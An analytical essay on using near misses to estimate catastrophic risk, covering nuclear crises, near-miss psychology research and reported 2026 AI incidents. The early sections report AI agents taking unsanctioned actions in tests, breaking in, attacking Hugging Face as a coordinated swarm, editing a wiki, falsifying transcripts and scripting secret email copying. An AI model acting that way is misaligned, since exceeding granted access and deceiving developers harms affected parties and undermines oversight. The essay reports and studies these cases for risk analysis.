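Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a September essay quoted in IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could be able to take over the whole internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He was describing what agents could do and gave no probability. The outcome he described is also far less severe than the one Hubinger was estimating.

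Reactor analysts could calculate how likely an incident had been to end in core damage because they had failure rates for the backup pumps. Nobody knows how often attempts to shut down a resisting AI system would fail, or how likely the later steps toward a catastrophe would be. Experts disagree about whether some of these steps are even possible. Analysts therefore have no measured value of q, the probability that an incident would have ended in catastrophe, for AI incidents.

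### What the counts measure

The incidents do provide rates of unauthorised action under test conditions, but these vary enormously. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8 percent of its runs, while Anthropic found break-ins in about one run in 23,500. AISI counted a wider range of actions and deliberately gave models internet access. Anthropic's figure covers many kinds of test in which a model could have got online but mostly had no reason to.

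The rate of unsanctioned actions also varied by model. Of the 10 AISI runs with such actions, nine involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21 percent of that model's runs) and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3 percent). The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in a combined 44 runs.

These runs were not independent, because some agents found and used accounts that earlier ones had left behind. The problem is far worse at OpenAI. If each of the 700 attacking agents counts as a dangerous event, the formula for a uniform prior, 1/(2 + k), gives a q of 0.14 percent. If the whole attack counts as one event, q is 33 percent. Counting it as one event is clearly better, since the agents were working together, but a single event provides almost no information about q.

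There is no agreed list of incidents either. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack and called it one of "80 known incidents". The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August. *AI*, a newsletter post by Parekh (2026), relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes.

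The definition of an incident matters. If q, the chance that an incident becomes a catastrophe, is one in 10,000, the annual risk of catastrophe is 0.8 percent with 80 incidents a year and 34 percent with 11.3 a day. The second figure is absurd because a q that seems reasonable for a serious break-in is far too high for the average entry in a much longer list. The incident rate r and q must therefore refer to the same kind of event.

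The count can also rise because people are paying more attention. The think tank's 30-day period included OpenAI's disclosure, which probably led people to report things they would otherwise have ignored. In November the US homeland security secretary passed on a contact's suggestion that superintelligence was behind a series of technology outages. IBTimes UK reports that investigators traced the outages to causes such as a router installation and a software bug.

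The opposite error is at least as likely. METR relies mostly on what companies make public and can't rule out much more severe incidents that the companies didn't report or notice. Anthropic's first break-ins happened in April, and it found them only because it went looking in July.

Even a perfect count would go out of date quickly. The assumption of constant risk was doubtful for nuclear war over decades, and it may not hold for AI even from one year to the next. When AISI tested OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, in simulations in September, it carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. Exposure is changing as well. According to Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), several banks have responded to the incidents by restricting which systems their own agents can reach and how long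 they can run.

### Warning or reassurance

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a conference in November that significant losses of control were already happening and could easily spread from cyberspace to financial markets. People who see the incidents as warnings usually raise their forecasts, or at least think others should.

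How far a forecast should rise depends on what the forecaster believed before. Suppose that in early 2026 an analyst gave a 30 percent chance that capable agents would often exceed their limits despite their training. If they did, she thought there was a 20 percent chance that safeguards would at some point fail to contain them over the next ten years, and if that happened, a 10 percent chance of human extinction. Her forecast was

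0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.6 percent.

After the summer she is almost certain of the first step, and her forecast rises to 2 percent. A colleague who had already given the first step a 90 percent probability raises his forecast only from 1.8 to 2 percent. The incidents, like one more burst tyre on Concorde, add little information for somebody who expected them.

But all of these incidents ended with limited harm, and in several a person or an automatic check stopped the attack early. If this persuades the analyst to lower her estimate for the second step from 20 to 5 percent, her forecast becomes 0.5 percent, slightly below where she started. To lower it that far, she has to assume that later agents will be about as easy to contain as those of July. Amodei assumes instead that capabilities will grow faster than safeguards. A more detailed history of July would not settle this disagreement, because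 it is about the systems of the next few years.

Anthropic's interpretation of its own incidents comes closest to being reassuring. It considers them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and expresses "cautious optimism" that better controls and further alignment work can overcome this type of risk. Of the models involved, only the most recent stopped by itself, but Anthropic admits that three uncontrolled incidents can't establish a trend, and the results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that newer models don't reliably behave better. Anthropic also has an interest in the problem being fixable.

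The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general argument for reassurance in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that a system would have to prove itself in less important work before anybody gave it control over anything critical. On that view, catching misbehaviour in a test is how the process should work. The argument is good for access that people grant, but weaker for the OpenAI incident, where, during the test meant to show whether they were safe, the agents took access that nobody had given them.

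The absence of an AI catastrophe since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is weak evidence that the risk is low. Four years of survival rule out only a constant annual risk above 53 percent. If the risk were 1 percent a year, roughly Hubinger's lower limit, there would be a 96 percent chance of four years without a catastrophe. Counting every release or conversation would give a much larger number of safe trials, but nearly all of them involved systems that were incapable of causing a catastrophe, so they are good evidence only about such systems.

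The incidents of 2026 have the same weakness. If we accept Bonta's figure of 80 and treat the incidents as independent, they rule out a q above 3.7 percent. But if q were 3.7 percent, another 80 incidents would have a 95 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, so this limit doesn't help anyone decide how worried to be.

### Who has to report a near miss

Better records would help with at least the early steps. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) draws on aviation and other fields that collect reports of near misses. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, including how training produced the behaviour.

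The law covers near misses only in part. Since January 2026 a California statute, SB 53, has required developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. Most categories of incident require death, injury or other actual harm, but one covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception in tests designed to elicit it is exempt. The falsified transcripts at OpenAI might fall into this category, since the company was testing for hacking and not for deception, but only if they showed a high enough risk.

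The European Union's code of practice for advanced AI also requires reports of serious incidents. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* identifies a gap in reporting for misaligned behaviour that causes neither a security incident nor measurable harm. In its example, OpenAI's agents had written to outside websites. Independent researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had been edited about 20 times in the previous decade. OpenAI had not disclosed the episode publicly, and it promised a framework for reporting such behaviour after the researchers published their findings (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026).

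Companies can disclose more than the law requires. In November OpenAI reported that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them. Under the European code, however, the incidents that companies must report go to regulators, not the public, so an outside forecaster can't use them to estimate r.

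## Errors that follow from mixing the two questions

Better reporting would give forecasters more near misses to work with, but they could still misinterpret them. They could easily take a peaceful outcome as a measure of how high the risk was, or use an estimate of past risk as a forecast. Even official documents can encourage these mistakes.

### Taking survival as proof of a low risk

The US government's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review included a graph of war deaths since 1600 as a share of world population. The graph showed a lower share since 1945 than in any earlier period, and the review implicitly credited nuclear weapons with saving these lives. James Scouras, in *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk*, describes a reanalysis that found serious faults in the graph. The researchers couldn't reproduce it from its cited source, and its bars covered periods of different lengths. In their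 corrected version, the death rate since the Second World War is comparable to that of many earlier times. Scouras adds that quiet periods typically follow major wars anyway.

Even a flawless graph of deaths would show only those that happened. Suppose that since 1945 a nuclear war had a 1 percent chance of starting each year and would have killed 10 percent of the world's population. Expected deaths would then have been 0.1 percent of the population a year. But there would also have been a 48 percent chance of reaching 2018 without a nuclear war, and in that case the graph would have looked exactly as it did.

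To find out whether nuclear weapons saved lives, we would have to compare this average toll with the deaths in conventional wars that the weapons prevented. The average toll depends on how likely nuclear war was, and the absence of nuclear war only puts an upper limit of about 4 percent a year on that probability.

### How people score a lucky escape

Experiments suggest that people treat a near miss much like a success. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated both well above the manager whose mission failed.

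Suppose 100 managers all take the same gamble, with a 25 percent chance of failure. About 75 will get good ratings and 25 bad ones, although all 100 made the same decision. An organisation that promotes the 75 will end up with managers who are used to gambling and winning.

In further experiments, participants who knew about an earlier near miss chose riskier options. This could be reasonable, because a dangerous event that ends safely is some evidence that such events usually end safely. But Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the calculated probability of failure from how risky a situation feels, and their results suggest that the feeling changed more than the probability.

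A later study makes it harder to defend the participants. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found that people told about a past near miss were less likely to buy flood insurance or to evacuate before a hurricane. In the hurricane experiment, the researchers stated the probability of damage and varied it, but the near miss still had a strong effect. Somebody who knows and trusts the stated probability has no reason to feel safer because an earlier storm did no harm. According to Newswise, professional risk experts made the same mistake as the general public.

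Near misses can also alarm people. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) used scenarios about evacuating a house, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. Near misses led to riskier decisions when people saw them as disasters that did not occur, but encouraged precautions when people saw them as disasters that almost happened.

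The difference may depend on details that are weak evidence about the risk. Suppose a hurricane leaves a house untouched. The owner may conclude that the house is safe if the rest of the street is also untouched, but start looking for insurance if a falling tree has crushed the car next door. *Close encounters*, Dillon's summary of this research, suggests that near misses mainly change how bad people imagine the consequences to be, not how likely they think the event is. If so, asking people for a probability might not reveal the effect.

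Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, repeated the hurricane result with three groups. One group learned of a near miss with no damage, another of a near miss with salient damage, and a third of neither. People in the first group were the least likely to protect themselves. They also became more optimistic in general, which partly explained the effect, but their willingness to take risks stayed the same.

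Dillon and Tinsley worked on all these experiments, so replications by other researchers would be valuable. The evidence from real storms is less clear. Dillon cites a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes that threatened South Carolina in 1996. Many residents left before Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in people's decisions. The study concerns a false alarm rather than an escape from a storm that hit, so it doesn't contradict the experiments, but it suggests that a past outcome may matter less when people face a real storm and fresh warnings.

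### Explaining peace and imagining war

People who estimate a past chance directly can give different answers to what is logically the same question. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found that professional observers of world politics judged the Cuban missile crisis differently when they had to explain why peace held than when they had to consider how war could have come.

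The chances of peace and of war must add up to 100 percent. Suppose a historian explains the peaceful outcome of a crisis by the caution of both leaders, and puts the chance of peace at 90 percent. She then considers how a war could have begun, and gives 10 percent each to a submarine firing its torpedo, an American invasion and a clash over Berlin. Her chance of war is now 30 percent, three times the 10 percent implied by her first answer. With one such crisis in 66 years, the annual risk would be 0.15 percent based on her first answer and 0.45 percent based on her second.

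It isn't clear which answer the historian should trust. Explaining an outcome can make it seem inevitable, but listing many possible wars can also inflate their total probability, because people are likely to give each vivid story at least a few percent. Lists of near misses may inflate readers' estimates in the same way. The historian should therefore answer both questions and reconcile the figures before using either in a forecast.

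Tetlock and Lebow also found that experts who were strongly committed to a general theory, and who liked explanations that settle a question, resisted such exercises more than others. They were more likely to reject the idea that an outcome they had already explained could easily have been different. So part of the disagreement over luck in nuclear history may come from how people think about history in general. This doesn't make either side wrong, since a general theory of why crises end peacefully could be true.

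### Judging an old forecast by one quiet decade

In the first decade of this century, several prominent people estimated the chance of a nuclear attack by terrorists. The physicist Richard Garwin gave 20 percent a year for an attack on an American or European city, which comes to 89 percent over ten years. Graham Allison and William Perry, a former defence secretary, each gave 50 percent for a decade. Matthew Bunn got 29 percent from a quantitative model, and the nuclear analyst David Albright put the figure below 1 percent. Scouras cites these numbers to show how widely the estimates differ.

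No terrorists have carried out a nuclear attack since then. One decade without an attack is weak evidence that Albright was right and the others were wrong. The table adds a hypothetical forecast of 10 percent and treats Albright's figure as exactly 1 percent.

| Forecast for the decade | Chance of a quiet decade | How strongly a quiet decade favours 1% over this forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 89% (Garwin) | 11% | 9 to 1 |
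| 50% (Allison, Perry) | 50% | 2 to 1 |
| 29% (Bunn) | 71% | 1.4 to 1 |
| 10% | 90% | 1.1 to 1 |

Suppose someone initially found Allison and Albright equally credible, so she forecast the average of their figures, about 25 percent. After one quiet decade, she should still give Allison's figure a 34 percent chance of being right. Looking back, she should then put the risk in that decade at about 17 percent, which is lower than her forecast but far above Albright's figure.

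A decade without an attack hardly distinguishes a forecast of 1 percent from one of 10 percent. It would take 32 such decades to favour the lower forecast by 20 to 1, but a single attack would favour the higher one by 10 to 1. Quiet periods are therefore much weaker evidence about forecasts of rare events than disasters are, and a forecaster who gives low probabilities will usually look good, even if those probabilities are too low.

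A single outcome can rule out few probability estimates. In 2005, the office of Senator Richard Lugar surveyed experts on the probability of a nuclear attack anywhere in the world in the next ten years. The 79 respondents gave answers from 0 to 100 percent. No attack occurred in those ten years, which refuted only the people who had answered 100. But we can criticise the survey without waiting for the outcome. The most common answer, between 1 and 9 percent, came from only 18 respondents, so Scouras concludes that most of the experts must have been wrong, whatever the true probability was. He also objects that the survey didn't ask about their assumptions or reasoning.

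A forecast can also change the outcome. Scouras thinks efforts to keep nuclear weapons and materials away from terrorists have largely succeeded so far. If warnings like Allison's encouraged governments to make those efforts, his figure could have been reasonable under the policies of 2004 but too high under later ones. A critic would then have to say which policies the estimate assumes.

### Counting the same danger twice

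A near miss should change an estimate only if the estimate doesn't already allow for it, which is often hard to tell. Kennedy and Bundy, for example, may already have allowed for surprises like the torpedo on B-59 in their estimates.

Suppose Kennedy meant 40 percent, near the middle of his range, and 25 points came from dangers he could name. The other 15 points were an allowance for things he didn't know about. Decades later, historians discover the torpedo and decide it alone added 10 points. If they raise his figure to 50 percent, they count some of the danger twice, because Kennedy's allowance already covered surprises like this one. If they instead count the torpedo as 10 of those 15 points, the total stays at 40 percent.

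They should raise his figure only if the torpedo was worse than the surprises he had allowed for. The total could fall if historians searched the archives thoroughly and found nothing else. With one such crisis every 50 years, counting the torpedo twice raises the forecast from 0.8 to 1 percent a year. The error would be much larger if historians added every later discovery this way.

Readers of Hellman can also count the 1962 crisis twice. His estimate of 1 percent a year already relies on the danger of that crisis, so learning how bad it was is not by itself a reason to raise the estimate to 2 percent. A reader would need to learn something that Hellman didn't know or gave too little weight.

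Readers can also count the same estimate twice when forecasters read one another's work. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord gives his personal estimates of the existential risk from various causes over the next 100 years. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, the blogger MichaelA says that knowing Ord's views shifts his own considerably. He therefore recommends that people also publish their independent impressions, meaning what they would believe if they ignored other people's opinions. In the comments he adds that if other estimates agree with Ord's, Ord may be right or people may have copied him.

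Suppose Ord puts a risk at 1 in 1,000 and a second forecaster privately puts it at 1 in 100. She reads Ord and publishes the geometric mean of the two estimates, about 1 in 316. A reader who then takes the geometric mean of the two published figures gets about 1 in 560. This gives Ord's judgement three quarters of the weight, although the reader thinks he has weighted both people equally. If he had known the second forecaster's independent impression and averaged that with Ord's figure, he would have got about 1 in 316.

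### Carrying safety from one hazard to another

Ryan Briggs used the many failed predictions of the end of the world to cast doubt on predictions that AI will bring about an apocalypse. *Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a reply to him, argues that this record is weak evidence because nobody would be around to notice a correct prediction. This reasoning relies on anthropic shadow, and Toby Crisford objected in the comments with the same argument about coins he had made elsewhere.

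A better reply is that failed predictions are evidence about a new one only if they have something in common with it. A prophecy that God will end the world on a certain date and a forecast about a technology rest on different arguments. Briggs thinks the two do have something in common. In his answer to the post, he says his main claim was that fears about AI closely resemble messianic prophecies, put in modern, secular terms. He also mentions a more charitable interpretation, that the danger is real but unfamiliar, so people describe it with stories they already know.

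Even if every prediction of doom were of the same kind, their record of failure would be only limited reassurance. With a uniform prior, 100 failures leave a 1 in 102 chance that the next prediction comes true, and a 1 percent chance of the world ending is not small. Suppose an analyst judges some disaster on its own merits and gives it a 10 percent chance. After reading Briggs, she thinks her reasons are equally likely to be sound or to come from the same habit of mind as the old prophecies, in which case the chance is 0.1 percent. Her estimate falls to about 5 percent, which is still too high to dismiss the danger.

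Natural risks are a more instructive example because their record is long. Ord argues that the risk of extinction from natural causes must be very low, since humans have survived for so long. If we take that time to be 200,000 years, survival rules out a constant risk above about 0.15 percent a century. But the argument applies less well to pandemics, even natural ones. According to MichaelA, Ord's reason is that society and technology have changed how pandemics start and spread. Frequent air travel makes them worse, while better medicine helps.

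The relevant record for pandemics is therefore much shorter. If we count only the roughly 70 years of widespread air travel, survival rules out only an annual risk above 4 percent, and a risk of 4 percent a year would make extinction within a century nearly certain. Nobody thinks the risk is anywhere near that high. Ord puts the risk from natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000 over the next century, but survival alone can't establish that figure, so a forecaster who wants to defend it needs evidence about diseases and medicine.

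Some evidence does carry over from one hazard to another. Suppose an analyst thinks governments are equally likely to be generally careful or careless with dangerous technologies. She gives a new technology a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe this century if they are careful and a 20 percent chance if they are careless, so her starting estimate is 11 percent. She then decides that the record of nuclear weapons is twice as probable if governments are careful as if they are careless. Her estimate for the new technology falls to 8 percent. It can't fall below 2 percent however good the nuclear record is, because even a careful government can fail to control something it doesn't understand.

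The same limit applies to bad news. If historians found that governments had been reckless with nuclear weapons, she should raise her estimate for the new technology, but not above 20 percent. And if different people will control the new technology, such as private companies, the nuclear record should change her estimate even less.

### From nuclear war to extinction

Hellman estimates the risk of a major nuclear war at 1 percent a year, which comes to 63 percent over a century if the risk stays constant. Ord puts the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 1,000. The second figure is more than 600 times smaller, so quoting both as "the risk from nuclear weapons" makes the two estimates seem to disagree enormously.

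But the outcomes are different. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, through extinction, a collapse from which humanity never recovers, or a permanent dystopia. He and Hellman could agree completely if about 1 nuclear war in 600 would have such a result. Other views about war are also compatible with Ord's figure:

| Annual risk of nuclear war | Chance of war in a century | Share of wars that must be existential to give 1 in 1,000 |
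|---|---|---|
| 0.015% (from Bundy's odds) | 1.5% | 1 in 15 |
| 0.5% (from Kennedy's lower odds) | 39% | 1 in 400 |
| 1% (Hellman) | 63% | 1 in 630 |
| 3% (top of Hellman's range) | 95% | 1 in 950 |

Two people might therefore both accept 1 in 1,000 even though one expects war and thinks humanity would nearly always recover, while the other thinks war is unlikely but far more dangerous. If the first cares only about how many people die in the next century, she should put more effort into preventing war than into preparing for its worst effects. For the second, food stores and recovery plans may be more valuable than she would guess from the low probability of war.

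Ord warns that each estimate could easily be a factor of 3 too high or too low. With Hellman's 63 percent, this means between 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,900 nuclear wars would be existential. MichaelA finds even that range surprisingly narrow for such a subject and thinks it may be reasonable to remain uncertain about the order of magnitude.

Scouras denies that nuclear war is an existential risk. He finds no credible scenario in which humans do not survive to repopulate the Earth, and he points out that earlier fears of extinction turned out to be mistaken. In 1942 physicists working on the atomic bomb considered whether it might ignite the atmosphere and calculated that this was virtually impossible. Later, people feared that fallout would poison the whole planet, and then that a war would destroy the ozone layer. The current worry is nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight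 and crops fail. Scouras says few scientists seem to think this could cause extinction.

Scouras's argument is mainly about whether anybody would survive, but Ord's definition also covers a permanent collapse. Scouras accepts that a nuclear war could kill billions of people and set civilisation back centuries. Such a war would not be existential if the survivors eventually recovered, but there is no comparable collapse in history from which to estimate how likely recovery would be.

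Even readers who find Scouras persuasive should allow for the possibility that he is wrong. Suppose a reader is 99 percent sure that no nuclear war could be existential, but thinks that if she is wrong, one war in six would be. She then puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 1 in 600 per war, which is the probability needed to reconcile Hellman's estimate with Ord's. So most of the risk in Ord's figure could come from the chance that the argument for survival is wrong.

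Near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis can inform only the first part of this calculation. Nathaniel Cooke, in an introduction to risk research for forecasters, criticises people who absorb Ord's table without considering how each disaster would unfold, and asks what would have to happen between "asteroid hits the Earth" and "the last human dies". Disaster researchers separate the hazard, which for nuclear war would include the explosions and the smoke, from people's exposure to it, their vulnerabilities and their ability to cope. Arkhipov's conversation with Savitsky on the tower of B-59 may be evidence about how easily a war could start, but not about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, how long harvests would fail, or whether the survivors could rebuild.

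New near misses should still raise an estimate of existential risk if they show that war is more likely, but by less than people might expect. If a forecaster doubles the estimated annual risk of war from 1 to 2 percent, the chance of at least one war in a century rises from 63 to 87 percent. If 1 in 630 wars would cause an existential catastrophe, the existential risk over the century rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 730.

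The Toba eruption may have been a near miss to extinction, if it really did reduce humanity to about 1,000 people. Nothing that happened during the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962 brought humanity that close to extinction, even if war was more likely than not.

The outcome being forecast can change unnoticed in other cases too. Ord's table gives a chance of about 1 in 10 for existential catastrophe from "unaligned artificial intelligence". MichaelA can't tell whether this covers only systems that pursue goals of their own or also, for example, systems that faithfully obey a malicious owner. A forecaster has to know which Ord meant before she can decide which AI incidents are relevant to his estimate.

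It is also difficult to assign a catastrophe to a single cause. Cooke imagines terrorists, radicalised by climate change, inequality and misinformation, who release several engineered diseases and kill everybody because governments respond badly. Calling this simply extinction from synthetic biology would be misleading. A limited nuclear war could similarly weaken governments and make some later disaster harder to survive. Whether that counts towards Ord's 1 in 1,000 depends on how he separates causes, and we can't settle that from the near misses of the Cold War.

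### What each estimate is for

An organisation can use a retrospective estimate to learn from events that did no damage, and airlines seem to need this help. In *Airline Safety Improvement through Experience with Near-Misses*, which a Georgetown University news story describes, Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found that airlines learned from accidents and from obviously dangerous near misses, but not from near misses without clear warnings of danger. Tinsley attributes such failures to learn partly to dysfunctional leadership and partly to more basic psychology.

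Estimating how likely each incident was to end in a crash would help an airline judge incidents by their danger rather than by how frightening they looked. Suppose one flight lands with smoke in the cabin, which had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a crash, and another lands uneventfully after a maintenance error that had a 1 in 100 chance. The crew and passengers will remember the smoke, but the airline should give more attention to the maintenance error. The airline would still need a separate forecast to decide how much to spend on prevention, since it doesn't need to spend more to prevent an error that mechanics can no longer make.

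Retrospective estimates also help us judge people who imposed a risk on others. With Lundgren's toll of 300 million deaths, a one in three chance of war in 1962 meant 100 million expected deaths, and even Bundy's one in 100 meant 3 million. The peaceful outcome doesn't excuse the leaders who took the risk, just as a drunk driver who gets home safely has still endangered everyone on the road. Repairs made after the crisis don't excuse them either, although they lower the forecast.

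However, we can't decide whom to blame from the past chance alone. Soviet leaders knew there were battlefield nuclear warheads in Cuba because they had sent them. Kennedy did not know, so it would be unfair to judge his decisions as if he had. His planners are a harder case, because they had seen the photograph of the rocket launcher. To judge them, we need to estimate how high a careful planner would have judged the risk from that photograph in October 1962. That estimate could be well below the past chance and still too high to justify recommending an invasion.

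A government deciding what to do now needs a forecast for the period its decision will affect. The Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has published since 1947, shows what can go wrong when a single scale is used to describe both general conditions and particular dangers. The *Bulletin* expresses the danger as minutes to midnight and has typically reset the clock every one to seven years. Scouras notes that the Cuban missile crisis came while the clock indicated a declining risk. The long-term trend may well have been downward, but a historian who used the clock to estimate the risk in October 1962 would miss the most dangerous weeks of the Cold War. A forecaster who treated the odds from those weeks as normal would overestimate the usual risk.

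A risk that was high in the past can be low now. For years the United States kept bombers in the air with nuclear weapons on board, and it stopped after several accidents. Even if these patrols had a 1 percent chance each year of causing an accidental nuclear explosion, the risk from them has been zero since they ended.

A defence minister who treats the two figures as answers to one question will make a mistake whichever she chooses. If she takes 1 percent as a forecast, she may spend money on preventing accidents to bombers that no longer fly armed. If she takes zero as a measure of the past, she may decide that the patrols were harmless and resume them in the next crisis. Averaging the two to get 0.5 percent would overstate today's risk and understate the risk from the patrols.

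Mixing the two questions also hides the most useful number, which is the difference between the past risk and the present one. Ending the bomber patrols removed a risk of 1 percent a year, or about 40 percent over 50 years. A minister who knows this can compare it with the cost of keeping the bombers on the ground, and with how much the same money could reduce the remaining dangers.
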